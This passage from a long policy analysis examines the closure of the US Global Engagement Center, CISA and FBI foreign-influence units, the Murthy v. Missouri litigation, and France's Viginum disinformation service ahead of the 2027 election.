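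The decree has wide exceptions. Officials may still criticise what Americans publish. The department may use detection tools internally against foreign threats, work with foreign governments on those threats, and recommend tools that show where foreign governments' content came from. The decree doesn't count crowdsourced systems such as Community Notes on X as fact-checking.

The Justice Department announced the settlement as "righting the historic wrong" of the Biden years. DiResta, who has faced similar accusations over her own research, correctly objects that no court found any such wrong. She also says the government's side had stopped wanting to win. Outsiders can infer little from the settlement about the strength of the case. Defendants normally make concessions to avoid losing more, but here the defendant agreed with the plaintiffs before the negotiations ended.

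The decree is also better protected than the center was. It lasts almost ten years, while the center lasted eight. A later administration cannot withdraw it by memo. Its amendment clause applies only if new technology makes the terms interfere with the department's lawful work, and any change must respect the decree's original purpose. If a future president revives the office, the publishers could challenge its choice of tools in court after giving the department several months to investigate and fix the problem.

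### What the auditors found

The department's inspector general examined whether the center was well run, and mostly concluded that it wasn't.

In the 2020 audit, the State Department Office of Inspector General reviewed all 39 awards from 2018 and found that the stated purpose of 38 fit the statute. This is the best evidence that the center generally kept to its foreign mandate, but comparing stated purposes with the law would not reveal what a grantee's product did elsewhere. The auditors then tested ten awards in detail. Nine had incomplete monitoring and evaluation plans, and in four the grantees' progress reports described the past quarter's activities without linking them to any measure of performance.

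The next review, the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Assistance Report* (2022), examined five agreements on Iran and found more worrying problems. In four of them, the center had assigned outside contractors to approve the work plans, a decision that federal policy reserves for government employees. In two cases, a contractor asked grantees to produce content on particular themes. The official overseeing the awards had not seen the contractor's requests and said that the resulting messages contradicted the department's guidance.

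The full inspection followed in September 2022. Contractors made up 70% of the workforce, and one division consisted of 43 contractors under an acting supervisor who also oversaw six other divisions. Some staff worried that contractors were deciding to publish reports without a government employee's approval. The center had lacked a presidentially appointed head for nearly half its existence. It had also received 26 workplace discrimination complaints in about twenty months, which the department's civil rights office considered a lot for a center of that size.

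Inspectors also found that the center supported other agencies' efforts, although the law required it to lead them. This was only partly the center's fault. The Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office had started their own programmes, some of which had far more money and also claimed the coordinating role. Even inside the State Department, the Middle East bureau refused to approve some of the center's projects, including one to counter Iranian propaganda in Syria.

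The most damaging finding was that the center's leaders could not accurately tell whether it was meeting its goals. Most of its evaluations covered counter-terrorism, which accounted for two of its ten strategic objectives. It had sent $8.5 million to 34 embassies over two years with no system for checking the results.

The inspectors still thought the center was generally effective in the supporting role it actually played. Officials elsewhere in government particularly praised its Russia and China teams and its help to countries facing Russian disinformation around elections. The inspectors did not recommend closing the center, and it accepted all 18 of their recommendations.

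These management failures also weakened the center's defence against the censorship charge. If it had tracked its grantees closely, it could have quickly shown what GDI and NewsGuard did with the money and who had approved the publicity.

### The lapse

Because of the sunset clause, the center would close unless Congress passed a bill to extend it. In late 2024 Republicans controlled the House, while Democrats held the Senate and the presidency. Divided government makes agencies safer in Lewis's data, but here it meant the center's opponents could block the extension.

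Members of Congress first tried to renew the center in the defence authorisation bill for 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Termination of the State Department’s Global Engagement Center* (2024), they proposed to extend it through fiscal year 2031. Their proposal also required the secretary of state, before funding any group, to certify to Congress that the money would not support partisan activity or unconstitutional censorship of Americans. Congress left these provisions out of the final act.

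The second attempt came on 17 December, when Tom Cole, a Republican, introduced a stopgap spending bill that would have extended the center for a year. Trump and Elon Musk attacked the bill as a whole, and the House never voted on it. Musk had also criticized the center itself, calling it the "worst offender" in government censorship in 2023, according to New Kontinent's *US nerve center to combat China and Russia global propaganda shut down*. Congress passed a different stopgap on 21 December without the extension, and the center closed two days later.

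The center closed after Congress let a deadline set in 2016 pass. The last chance of an extension was lost when a much larger bill was dropped. At a later U.S. House of Representatives hearing, the majority overstated Congress's role by saying it had terminated the center after a committee investigation exposed it. The investigations probably do explain why the center had so few Republican defenders by the deadline, and why the longer renewal failed.

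### R/FIMI and the closure

Before the lapse, the department arranged to transfer staff, money and activities to other public diplomacy offices. The main successor was the Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference office, known as R/FIMI because the department uses the letter R for its public diplomacy branch.

The New Civil Liberties Alliance (2025), whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs in the Texas case, accused the Biden administration of sidestepping Congress by renaming the center. The charge is politically fair, but the legal case for it is weaker. The expiry of section 1287 ended the center's special mandate but did not bar the department from countering foreign propaganda, and the Congressional Research Service expected that work to continue under congressional oversight. However, the reorganised office, R/FIMI, had no statute of its own, so a new secretary could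 abolish it without asking Congress.

Rubio closed the Center's successor office on 16 April 2025. Darren Beattie, a political appointee, organised the dismissals. ASIS International, a trade association for security professionals, reported that officials had told The New York Times that Beattie had earlier gained access to current and former employees' email accounts to look for evidence that they had censored conservatives. Rubio explained the decision in an article for The Federalist, which was still suing his department.

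In September 2025 Beattie told The Daily Wire, another plaintiff, that the department was dismantling what remained of the center's work, according to the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *Prompted by NCLA’s Suit, State Dep’t Comes Clean and Ends Scheme* (2025). Press reports that month said the department had also told European governments it was ending Biden-era agreements to cooperate against foreign information manipulation.

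### Was closure justified?

Rubio said the office had used taxpayers' money "to actively silence and censor the voices of Americans", as quoted in The Hill's *Rubio ends controversial State Department hub tracking foreign disinformation*. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the center "an un-American assault on free speech" in the committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025).

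The record shows that the center promoted companies without separating their foreign work from their judgements on the American press, which was careless for an office with a strictly foreign mandate. It does not show that the center's money bought censorship. The payments to GDI and NewsGuard totaled $150,000, about 0.2% of the center's 2020 budget. The small sum would not excuse censorship, but proving the charge would require showing that advertisers or platforms acted against the two publishers because of the center's support, and no court ever tested that link.

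Closing the office was an overly broad response to carelessness. The certification rule that Congress dropped in 2024 was aimed at this problem. The decree that the Trump administration later signed also addresses it, by restricting domestic uses of these tools while leaving the department free to work against foreign propaganda. If those terms are enough to protect Americans' speech, the department could have adopted them in April 2025 and kept the office open.

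More evidence supports the charge of waste, since the inspector general documented poor supervision and found that the center could not measure its results. But that evidence describes the center in 2021, and the inspectors considered the problems fixable. A secretary mainly concerned with waste would have wanted to know how many of the 18 recommendations the center had carried out, and whether R/FIMI had taken over its contractors and practices.

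Democrats objected that closing the office ceded the information space to Russia and China, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*. This is plausible, but the loss is hard to measure because in 2022 the center could not show which of its programmes worked. By the center's own assessment, its *Pillars* report had significantly reduced the reach of Russian proxy sites on social media.

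Other agencies could in principle cover some of the loss, because several were already doing similar work with larger budgets. They were less obvious substitutes for the center's diplomatic work, such as helping a foreign government verify a suspected Russian campaign before an election or building a partnership with Australia. The department can still do this work under the decree, but in 2025 it dismissed the people who did it and ended the agreements they worked under.

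## The US foreign-influence units at CISA, the FBI and the intelligence director's office

In 2025 the Trump administration also closed or shrank three units that dealt with foreign influence inside the United States. One was the election misinformation team at CISA, the cybersecurity agency in the Department of Homeland Security. The others were the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the Foreign Malign Influence Center in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies. The administration cut back the center even though it was the only one of the three with its own statute.

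| | CISA team | FBI task force | Foreign Malign Influence Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding instrument | Internal decision, 2018 | Decision by the FBI director, 2017 | Statute, December 2019 |
| Task | Track and rebut false claims about elections | Investigate covert foreign influence and warn platforms | Combine intelligence on foreign influence and warn officials |
| Size | Four current members in February 2025 | About 80 agents in 2022, according to the journalist Matt Taibbi | No public figure |
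| What ended or shrank it | CISA put staff on leave, early February 2025 | Attorney general's memo, 5 February 2025 | ODNI announcement, 20 August 2025 |

All three units began during Donald Trump's first term. Lewis's measure of political hostility would therefore classify Trump as a friendly president in 2025, because his party also held the White House when the units began. Carpenter and Lewis's theory that politicians turn against an agency after a visible episode fits better. In November 2020 Trump fired CISA's director, Christopher Krebs, who had publicly rejected claims that fraud decided the election.

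Congress created CISA in 2018 through a law that does not mention misinformation. CISA's misinformation team began as an internal task force on foreign influence, and in 2021 officials widened its remit to false claims of any origin. FBI director Christopher Wray founded the bureau's task force, the Latin Times reported. Its agents could open criminal investigations as well as monitor foreign influence. The bureau used the task force against people accused of working to influence American policy on behalf of other countries, according to CyberScoop.

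The center opened only in September 2022, after Congress funded it. Before the 2024 election, it helped alert the public to a Russian video that falsely showed someone destroying mail-in ballots in Pennsylvania, according to an Associated Press story carried by Newsday.

### Switchboarding

Much of the dispute over CISA and the FBI goes back to the 2020 election and a practice that CISA staff called switchboarding. A county official who saw a post giving the wrong voting date, for example, could report it to CISA or to the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that CISA partly funded. CISA forwarded the report to the platform, whose staff decided whether the post broke the company's rules. Brian Scully, who led the CISA team, acknowledged under oath in 2023 that a report would normally lead a platform to check the post against its rules. CISA's emails carried a disclaimer that the agency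 was not asking for any particular action and would not reward or punish a company for its response.

The FBI also passed on to the platforms posts with false information about when and how to vote. Elvis Chan, an agent who dealt with the platforms, testified that they took down about half of what the bureau flagged. The Election Integrity Partnership, a group of university and private researchers, sent its own reports and found that platforms had labelled, restricted or removed 35% of the links in them.

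The companies turned down half or more of the reports, so they were not simply obeying orders. But many of the posts came from Americans, who usually had no way of knowing that a federal agency had passed on a complaint about their posts. Passing on complaints is easy to defend when a post gives the wrong election date, but much harder when it makes a disputed claim about fraud, because the officials who report it may be the people it accuses. CISA did not repeat the practice for the 2022 elections.

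### Murthy v. Missouri

Missouri and Louisiana sued in May 2022. Several individuals joined them, including critics of pandemic lockdowns and Jim Hoft, who runs the right-wing site Gateway Pundit. The plaintiffs claimed that the White House, health agencies, CISA, the FBI and others had pressured platforms into removing lawful posts about COVID-19, the 2020 election and Hunter Biden's laptop. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so they had to show that officials were effectively responsible for the removals.

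In July 2023 Terry Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana, found that the plaintiffs would probably win, and barred officials at many agencies from urging platforms to remove protected speech. That September the Fifth Circuit appeals court threw out nine of his ten prohibitions and limited the last to coercion and "significant encouragement". It found that the FBI had probably done both. The court at first dropped CISA from the order but put it back in October, finding that CISA had facilitated the FBI's contacts with platforms and pushed the companies towards stricter rules on election posts.

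The Supreme Court reversed this 6–3 in June 2024, without deciding whether anyone had violated the First Amendment. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that the plaintiffs lacked standing. They wanted an order about future conduct, so at least one of them had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict their posts because of something a particular agency did. The lower courts had mostly treated the agencies as one group and the platforms as another, but Barrett required evidence connecting a specific agency to a specific removal.

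Hoft's claim against the FBI shows how demanding this was. He blamed the bureau for encouraging Twitter's policy on hacked material, but Twitter had acted against his post about Hunter Biden under its separate policy on intimate images. Barrett wrote that many of Doughty's factual findings appeared to be clearly erroneous.

The majority did not decide how much encouragement from officials turns a company's decision into the government's. Threats were already clearly unlawful, because the Court had unanimously held a month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent found that one plaintiff had standing, but it focused on White House pressure on Facebook over COVID-19 rather than on CISA or the FBI.

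The case went back to Doughty, and the Trump administration settled it in March 2026. *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, from MTSU's Free Speech Center, lists CISA, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the surgeon general's office as the agencies bound by the decree, but not the FBI. According to Particle News, the decree lasts ten years and bars those agencies from threatening or directing five platforms to suppress protected speech. It covers only posts by the individual plaintiffs and the two states' official accounts. Officials may still share information with platforms and call a post wrong, as long as they make no threat.

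This settlement is much narrower than the State Department's decree in the Daily Wire case. CISA could probably resume switchboarding for most posts without violating the settlement. The Louisiana Attorney General announced it with a quotation calling the government's conduct "blatantly unconstitutional", but that phrase comes from the three dissenting justices and Doughty, and the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the conduct was unconstitutional. In May the Justice Department (2026) settled a related suit by the writer Alex Berenson, again with no ruling on the main question.

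### The House inquiries

Republicans won the House in the 2022 midterms and set up a subcommittee, led by Jim Jordan, on the "weaponization" of the federal government. In a June 2023 staff report, the subcommittee accused CISA of colluding with platforms and researchers to censor Americans, and of hiding this by moving the work to the Center for Internet Security and removing references to domestic misinformation from its website.

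The documents support some of this. CISA's website had described its work as covering domestic misinformation, and officials later changed the wording to emphasise foreign operations. Notes show that a group of outside advisers to CISA discussed how to use other organisations so that the agency's messages would not look like government propaganda. The Atlantic Council and Stanford University were both members of the Election Integrity Partnership. An Atlantic Council employee wrote in a 2020 email that the partnership had begun at CISA's request, but Stanford denied this.

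The subcommittee's report on CISA cited no case of the agency threatening a company. CISA replied that it had never censored speech or facilitated censorship. Its denial that it censored speech is more convincing than its denial that it facilitated censorship, because it forwarded posts to companies that had the power to remove them.

Laura Dehmlow, who led the FBI's task force, told the subcommittee about a call with Twitter in October 2020, on the day the New York Post published its story about Hunter Biden's laptop. The FBI had held the laptop since 2019. An FBI analyst on the call confirmed that it was real, and an FBI lawyer cut in to say there would be no further comment. When Facebook asked later that day, the FBI declined to comment. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote to Jordan in 2024 that the FBI had warned the company to expect a Russian operation about the Biden family,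 and that Facebook had therefore limited the story's reach while fact-checkers reviewed it.

The subcommittee also showed that the FBI had forwarded lists of suspect accounts from Ukraine's security service to platforms without checking them properly. One list included a Russian-language account that belonged to the US State Department. The FBI generally answered that it gave companies information about foreign actors and the companies made their own decisions. This is a fair answer to a charge of coercion but does not excuse passing on bad information or withholding a correction. In July 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the department had no specific policy on sharing such information with social media companies until that February, more than six years after Wray founded the task force.

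These are good reasons for written rules, a log of every report and an outside auditor, but weaker reasons for closing a unit that also investigated foreign agents.

### The closures of February 2025

Trump signed an executive order against federal censorship on 20 January 2025. Kristi Noem, his choice to run the Department of Homeland Security, had just told senators that CISA had "gotten far off mission" with its work on misinformation, the Daily Herald reported.

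Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI task force on 5 February, her first day as attorney general. The order was on the fourth page of one of 14 memos, according to NBC Connecticut. Bondi wrote that closing the task force would free resources and "end risks of further weaponization". Jenner & Block's *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement* explains that in the same memo she told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who lobby for foreign governments to register. The FBI therefore lost a specialist team and much of its reason to pursue the less serious cases.

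CISA started putting staff on leave in the same week. CyberScoop counted among them four current members of the misinformation team, two people who had left it within the past four years, and two others who worked on election misinformation. A reorganisation would not normally include people who had already moved to other jobs, so this looks at least partly like punishment for past work. CISA also put on leave ten specialists from a different division who worked with state and local election officials, according to iNFOnews' *US cyber agency puts election security staffers who worked with the states*.

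Bridget Bean, CISA's acting director, then ordered a review of every position and programme related to election security since Trump's first term, CBS News reported. In a letter dated 4 March, CISA (2025) told Joseph Morelle, a Democratic congressman, that it had completed an initial review under Trump's executive order, but it did not give him a copy. In April, Padilla and Morelle (2025) asked for a copy for the third time and wrote that the agency had confirmed little except a pause in its election security work. Around the same time, the administration cut $10 million from two cybersecurity initiatives, one of which served election officials, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025).

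None of this required a vote in Congress, because both units rested on internal decisions.

### How ODNI shrank a statutory center

The Foreign Malign Influence Center should have been harder to close because it was set up under a statute that only Congress could repeal before it expired at the end of 2028. But on 20 August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that her office (ODNI) would merge the center's core functions into other offices. Gabbard accused the center of a "hyper-focus" on elections and said the Biden administration had used it to justify suppressing free speech. The move was part of a plan to cut ODNI by more than 40% (ODNI, 2025).

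Journalists wrote that Gabbard was ending the center, but ODNI's fact sheet on the plan uses the milder phrase "refocusing functions". That phrase is closer to the legal position, because Gabbard could not repeal the statute but could move nearly everyone who worked under it.

The statute establishes the center, lists its functions and requires reports to Congress. It sets no minimum staff or budget. The director of national intelligence chooses the center's head, who has no removal protection. Directors have periodically reorganised ODNI to suit an administration's priorities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)*. ODNI can argue that it is still meeting its obligations if another office writes the center's assessments.

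A lawsuit would have been difficult. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review how an agency divides a lump sum that Congress gave it without conditions. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), it held that plaintiffs can force an agency to take a specific action the law requires, but not to do its general job better. State election officials who stopped receiving warnings would also have struggled to show a legal right to them.

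The Republican majority in Congress was not trying to save the center. Three weeks before Gabbard's announcement, the Senate Intelligence Committee had approved a bill to close it. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes a slower process, in which ODNI would submit a plan within 90 days and wait at least a year after the bill became law before starting to wind the center down.

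The final law, U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), dates from December 2025. Its title on ODNI closes two other bodies but does not change the influence center's statute. In that title, Congress demanded an account of what had happened to the staff of one of the two, a center on weapons proliferation and biosecurity, but made no similar demand about the influence center. If Congress had kept the committee's timetable, the wind-down could not have begun until December 2026, after the midterm elections.

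The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also does not list the center among the offices that senators proposed to repeal. The center therefore still has a legal basis, and a future director could restaff it before the end of 2028 without a new founding law. A statute also gives Congress more ways to respond to cuts, though it helps only if enough members want to enforce it. The Cipher Brief noted that Congress had fewer options when Gabbard made cuts at a related cyber intelligence center, because it had never put that center into statute.

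### The November 2026 midterms

American intelligence agencies were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts to influence voters before the elections of 3 November 2026. The channels for warning election officials had weakened more. CNN reported that they were at their weakest since 2016, as quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). The Brennan Center, which campaigns on voting issues, said the influence center's old duties were fragmented among several offices.

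In 2024 CISA ran a war room for state and local officials, briefed reporters every few hours and taught the public about foreign disinformation. The New York Times expected it to be largely absent on election day in 2026, according to Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The agency had lost about a third of its workforce. It did hold a security call with state officials 85 days before the vote, PBS News reported, and offered more help in the autumn. Some officials thought the renewed support came too late, according to DiMolfetta's *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (2026), though Arizona still planned to accept federal help on election day.

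States tried to fill the gap themselves. Johnson (2026), in *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates*, found that some officials no longer trusted federal directives and feared criminal investigation if they ignored them. More money for CISA would not quickly restore that trust. Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, reported that the administration was proposing to cut another $700 million from the agency's budget in 2027, which could mean 900 more layoffs.

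The closest available measure of the closures' effect is a count of briefings. In NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*, Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's Republican secretary of state, recalled 30 federal threat briefings in 2020 and none in the year of the interview. This shows that a service stopped, but not that more foreign propaganda reached voters or changed any votes. To test for those effects, researchers would need to compare influence campaigns before and after the closures and account for AI, which has made deceptive messages cheaper to produce, according to *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A count of publicly exposed campaigns would be a poor guide, because the government has dismissed or reassigned many of the people who used to expose them.

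## France's Viginum, since 2021

Viginum is a French government service of about 60 staff that looks for covert foreign campaigns on social media and websites. It has no statute of its own. Like the CISA team and the FBI task force, it rests on an executive decision that a later government could reverse. It has worked under six prime ministers and is still growing, but all six served under President Emmanuel Macron, so it has not yet faced a change of power like the one that preceded the American closures. The presidential election of April 2027 could bring one.

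### Origins and legal basis

In an early 2025 interview with The Record (*Focus on Elon Musk's algorithms, not his words, says France's disinformation agency*), Viginum's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, traced the service to a series of crises. In 2017 hackers stole emails from a presidential campaign, and an influence operation used slightly altered versions of them. After a terrorist murdered the schoolteacher Samuel Paty in 2020, foreign actors spread accusations that France was Islamophobic. The government then decided it needed a permanent team of analysts.

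France adopted the decree founding Viginum on 13 July 2021, six weeks after a public hearing in parliament, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted decree establishing the French agency to fight foreign disinformation (Viginum)*. The decree put Viginum inside the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister and also houses the national cybersecurity agency. Sweden, by contrast, made its equivalent a separate agency.

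A French decree needs no vote in parliament, but two outside institutions, the Conseil d'État (Council of State) and the CNIL (the data protection authority), reviewed Viginum's legal framework. The Conseil d'État advises the government on draft laws and decrees and is also the highest administrative court. The CNIL gave its opinion on a second decree, issued in December 2021, that let Viginum collect personal data.

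### The four tests

Viginum treats an operation as foreign digital interference only if it meets four tests:

1. The content is false or misleading.
2. The spread is artificial or automated, for example through fake accounts, bots or secretly paid influencers.
3. A foreign actor is involved, whether or not it is a state.
4. The operation threatens France's fundamental interests.

Dhiver said the first test matters less to the service than the second, because a state agency should not rule on what is right or wrong. "We are not the Ministry of Truth," she told The Record. The fourth test is broad. The fundamental interests listed in the penal code include national independence, territorial integrity, security, diplomacy, and scientific and economic potential, according to the Conseil d'État's *Avis sur un projet de loi* (2026).

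An investigation from May 2024 shows how the tests work together. Riots had broken out in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, over a plan to give more residents a vote in local elections. Viginum found accounts on X and Facebook circulating images that accused French police of killing independence supporters.

People had died in the riots, so the first test depended on the specific accusation in the images, which were montages that Viginum judged misleading. On the second test, Viginum found that accounts had posted the same material in a coordinated way. On the third, it linked the network to Azerbaijan, which was in a diplomatic dispute with France and denied any involvement. The fourth was the easiest to meet, because the accusation could have led to more violence on French territory. According to Dhiver, the government published the findings because of that risk.

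Viginum does not deal with domestic actors, so its remit did not cover New Caledonians who were angry with the police and shared the images themselves. The case concerned the network that pushed the images, and Viginum did not have to take a view on the voting reform.

It is often harder to establish that a foreign actor is involved. Before the municipal elections of March 2026, Viginum investigated an operation it named Rokh Solis, which used a supposed radical Islamist group to divide the public. An X account named "LeBlogdeSophie" promoted posters in Marseille. To an ordinary reader, this would have looked like French people arguing about French politics. Viginum pointed to several markers of foreign involvement and found that few people had seen the material despite many attempts to amplify it.

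Viginum cannot order a platform to remove anything, but it can pass technical findings to Arcom, the French media regulator, under an agreement signed in July 2024. Otherwise its main tool is publicity, which it doesn't control. Dhiver said that going public is "always a political decision" that ministers and officials make collectively.

### Limits on data

Public posts are still personal data under European law, and posts about elections often reveal political opinions, which the law treats as especially sensitive. In 2021 the CNIL was concerned about the scale of collection, because a search for foreign accounts also gathers posts from ordinary French users, and nobody can tell the two apart until the posts have been collected. The government had to ask for the CNIL's opinion but did not have to follow it.

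The resulting rules were fairly strict. They covered only platforms with at least five million unique visitors a month. Staff could use automated collection only once they suspected an operation, not for general monitoring. The rules also limited how long Viginum could collect data and how long it could keep it.

In 2024 a Sénat committee of inquiry recommended removing the threshold, allowing automated collection during monitoring, and lengthening both periods. This strongly suggests that the limits had affected Viginum's work. There was also a practical case for the changes, since a campaign can begin on a small forum and reach a large platform only once it is well established. But the CNIL had most reason to worry about automated monitoring without prior suspicion, and the committee proposed this without adding a new outside check.

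An ethics and scientific committee also follows Viginum's work. A member of the Conseil d'État chairs it, and the other members come from fields such as diplomacy, the judiciary, research and the media. It reports every year to the prime minister and can make recommendations, but it cannot stop an investigation or order that one be made public. It is attached to the SGDSN, the secretariat that runs Viginum.

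### Is it too close to the government?

A prime minister could, in principle, publicize the operations that hurt allies and keep quiet about those that hurt rivals. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because they see only the published cases. In 2024 Viginum published five reports, one of which covered 43 operations around the Paris Olympics.

A government can have a good reason not to publish its findings about a disinformation operation. Most operations reach very few people, and an official announcement can bring them a larger audience. In August 2026 French media widely covered fake stories about three likely presidential candidates, Édouard Philippe, Raphaël Glucksmann and Gabriel Attal. Very few internet users had seen the originals, according to RTL's *Ingérences russes* (2026). But a government that wants to hide a finding can give the same reason, and Viginum's rules leave outsiders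 unable to tell whether it is sincere.

Parliament provides the most visible check. Viginum's head or deputy head appeared before committees at least four times between November 2025 and October 2026. One hearing, on interference in elections, was closed to the public, but deputies then released a transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires culturelles et de l’éducation* (2026). This is much better than the State Department's treatment of Congress over the Global Engagement Center's grants. Still, the hearings depend on what officials choose to tell deputies, and they aren't an audit of the case files.

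Viginum's public reports concentrate on foreign networks and do not show it pursuing French opposition politicians. This is reassuring about its conduct so far, but it is weaker evidence that its safeguards work, because no government is known to have tested them by asking Viginum to do something improper.

### Foreign and domestic speech

The third test is meant to keep Viginum out of arguments among French people. Dhiver said the service always tries to establish whether a foreign perpetrator launched an operation.

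Elon Musk, a foreigner, has shared false claims about European politics on X, the platform he owns. Dhiver said Musk has a right to comment as a citizen, and that the proper question is whether X's algorithm secretly boosts or hides some content. That fits the four tests, because a man posting under his own name is not using artificial means, however large his audience, but a platform that covertly changes what people see might be. Viginum was helping French regulators examine whether X was doing this.

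Viginum must leave domestic politics alone, but politicians do not always separate it from foreign interference. During an Assemblée nationale inquiry into Islamist movements and their ties to elected officials, a questioner asked the SGDSN whether Islamists and representatives of far-left parties were converging, and then asked about Viginum's work on foreign interference. A deputy is entitled to ask both questions, but the service has to be careful about answering them together.

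A bill that the government sent to parliament in July 2026 would blur the line further. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à la lutte contre les ingérences étrangères* (2026) would let a judge order online services to stop the deliberate, massive and artificial spread of clearly false claims that threaten certain national interests. The wording closely resembles three of Viginum's tests but does not require a foreign actor. The Conseil d'État noticed this omission, pointed out that the government's impact study described no domestic cases, and told the government to supply some if it thought the risk was real. It also narrowed the bill to serious and imminent harm, and then judged the restriction on speech proportionate.

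The bill gives judges the removal power, with a right of appeal, so Viginum would still have no authority over posts. But its analysts are well placed to supply evidence for such cases, and they might face pressure to do so in disputes with no foreign involvement.

The wider idea of "domestic interference" has already drawn criticism. *Délit "d'ingérence intérieure"* (2026), an Atlantico opinion piece about a separate Senate report, accused legislators of building a system to police opinion. That accusation is overstated for Viginum, whose third test rules out such work, but it would be a fair warning if a future government removed that test.

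### Proposals for reform

The 2024 Senate inquiry made the most detailed proposals. Dominique de Legge, of the conservative Republicans, chaired it, and the Socialist Rachid Temal wrote its report, the Sénat's *Lutte contre les influences étrangères malveillantes* (2024). The report's fourth recommendation was to turn Viginum into an agency with autonomous management, still under the SGDSN's supervision. The report also called for budget documents to show Viginum's funding and staffing clearly.

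Autonomous management would probably have made it easier to hire specialists and plan spending. It would have done little to reduce political control, because the SGDSN would still have supervised the agency and the inquiry did not propose taking decisions about publication away from ministers. A separate budget line would have helped Parliament and the press notice early if the agency was being weakened, as their US counterparts did when the State Department left the Global Engagement Center's money unspent.

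Viginum remains a service inside the SGDSN, but other recommendations from the inquiry have been followed. The inquiry asked for a national strategy, and the government has since adopted one, with plans to improve detection, coordinate the state's response and cut off advertising money for foreign operations. The inquiry also asked Viginum to take on training, and the service now runs an academy that teaches civil society groups about interference.

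### The 2026 elections and the service today

Officials judged the threat to the municipal elections of 15 and 22 March 2026 to be high even though the elections were local, according to IRIS (2026), a French think tank. Before the vote, Viginum and other state services set up a network to coordinate their work, a deputy recalled in the Assemblée nationale's *Troisième séance du mardi 24 mars 2026* (2026). Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu presented the results on 11 June using a Viginum report. He met the political parties at the same time and released two Viginum reports, according to Journal du Net's *Sébastien Lecornu alerte sur des menaces lourdes d'ingérences pour la présidentielle 2027* (2026).

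The Haut-commissariat à la stratégie et au plan, the government's planning office, reported in *Contre les ingérences, pour un nouveau bouclier démocratique, français et européen !* (2026) that an information attack attributable to Russian actors had targeted several candidates' campaigns in the municipal elections. It called Viginum essential but "only reactive". This is partly by design, since the service can act only after someone has launched an operation. Viginum is also small, with 61 posts and six more to come, according to Paquette's *Ingérences étrangères* (2026). Its operating budget rose from €2.5 million in 2025 to €3.6 million in 2026, with another €6 million for rent and salaries and €1 million from the SGDSN, mainly for the academy. The total is around a fifth of what the Global Engagement Center received in 2024, although the American center also funded other organisations.

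Marc-Antoine Brillant, who heads Viginum, has told deputies that he doesn't necessarily need much more money, because a larger service risks becoming rigid. Paquette expected a ceiling of 85 to 90 people. Staying small may also protect the service politically, since it gives out no large grants and so has avoided the kind of dispute over grantees that damaged the Global Engagement Center.

By 20 October Viginum had identified about a hundred foreign operations aimed at the presidential election, according to Public Sénat's *Protéger face aux ingérences numériques étrangères* (2026). By 4 December the figure was just over 150. To his credit, Brillant played down the threat his service exists to counter, calling the operations "very crude and clumsy" in LCP's *Ingérences étrangères* (2026) and saying they often had little or no visibility or impact. The count therefore shows how much analysts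 are finding, but gives very little indication of whether foreign operations are changing votes. Dhiver acknowledged that nobody has a reliable method for measuring their long-term effect.

### What the 2027 election could change

A new president will appoint a prime minister, who will control the SGDSN and can amend Viginum's decree. The law doesn't protect the head of the service from removal. If the new government wanted to change the rules on personal data, it would have to consult the Conseil d'État and the CNIL again, but it could reject their advice.

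The courts offer somewhat more protection. Opponents could ask the Conseil d'État, sitting as a court, to annul a decree that extended Viginum's monitoring to domestic speech. French rules on who may bring such a case are looser than the standing rules that defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*, so a civil liberties group would have a realistic chance of a hearing. The courts would be less useful for stopping a government from closing Viginum, because no statute requires France to have such a service.

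The main parties appear to have said little about Viginum itself, though the 2024 inquiry suggests that it has supporters among both conservatives and Socialists. In October 2026 senators complained that the interference bill did not go far enough (David, *La présidentielle déjà ciblée par « une centaine d’opérations » numériques d’ingérences étrangères*, 2026). By December the bill's rapporteur, Jean Terlier, wanted to add limits on private loans to parties (La Lettre, *Ingérences étrangères*, 2026). These are signs of support for the policy, but not promises to keep Viginum.

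The far-right National Rally's attitude to Viginum is the hardest to judge. La Lettre's *Budget* (2026) reported that the party's deputies singled out six independent authorities during the autumn budget debate. Viginum is not an independent authority, so this is at most a hint about the party's attitude to monitoring bodies. The party could come to see the service as partisan. The summer's fake stories targeted Philippe, Glucksmann and Attal, all pro-European opponents of the party, and accurate warnings about such attacks could look like government help for their campaigns. Viginum has been building contacts with all the parties, which should make that suspicion easier to answer.

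A government that disliked Viginum might not need to amend the decree. Ministers already help decide what the public is told, so they could stop publishing reports about a friendly country while keeping the staff, the budget and the four tests. The ethics committee could object in its annual report to the prime minister, and deputies could ask about it at the next hearing, but neither could force the government to publish the reports.

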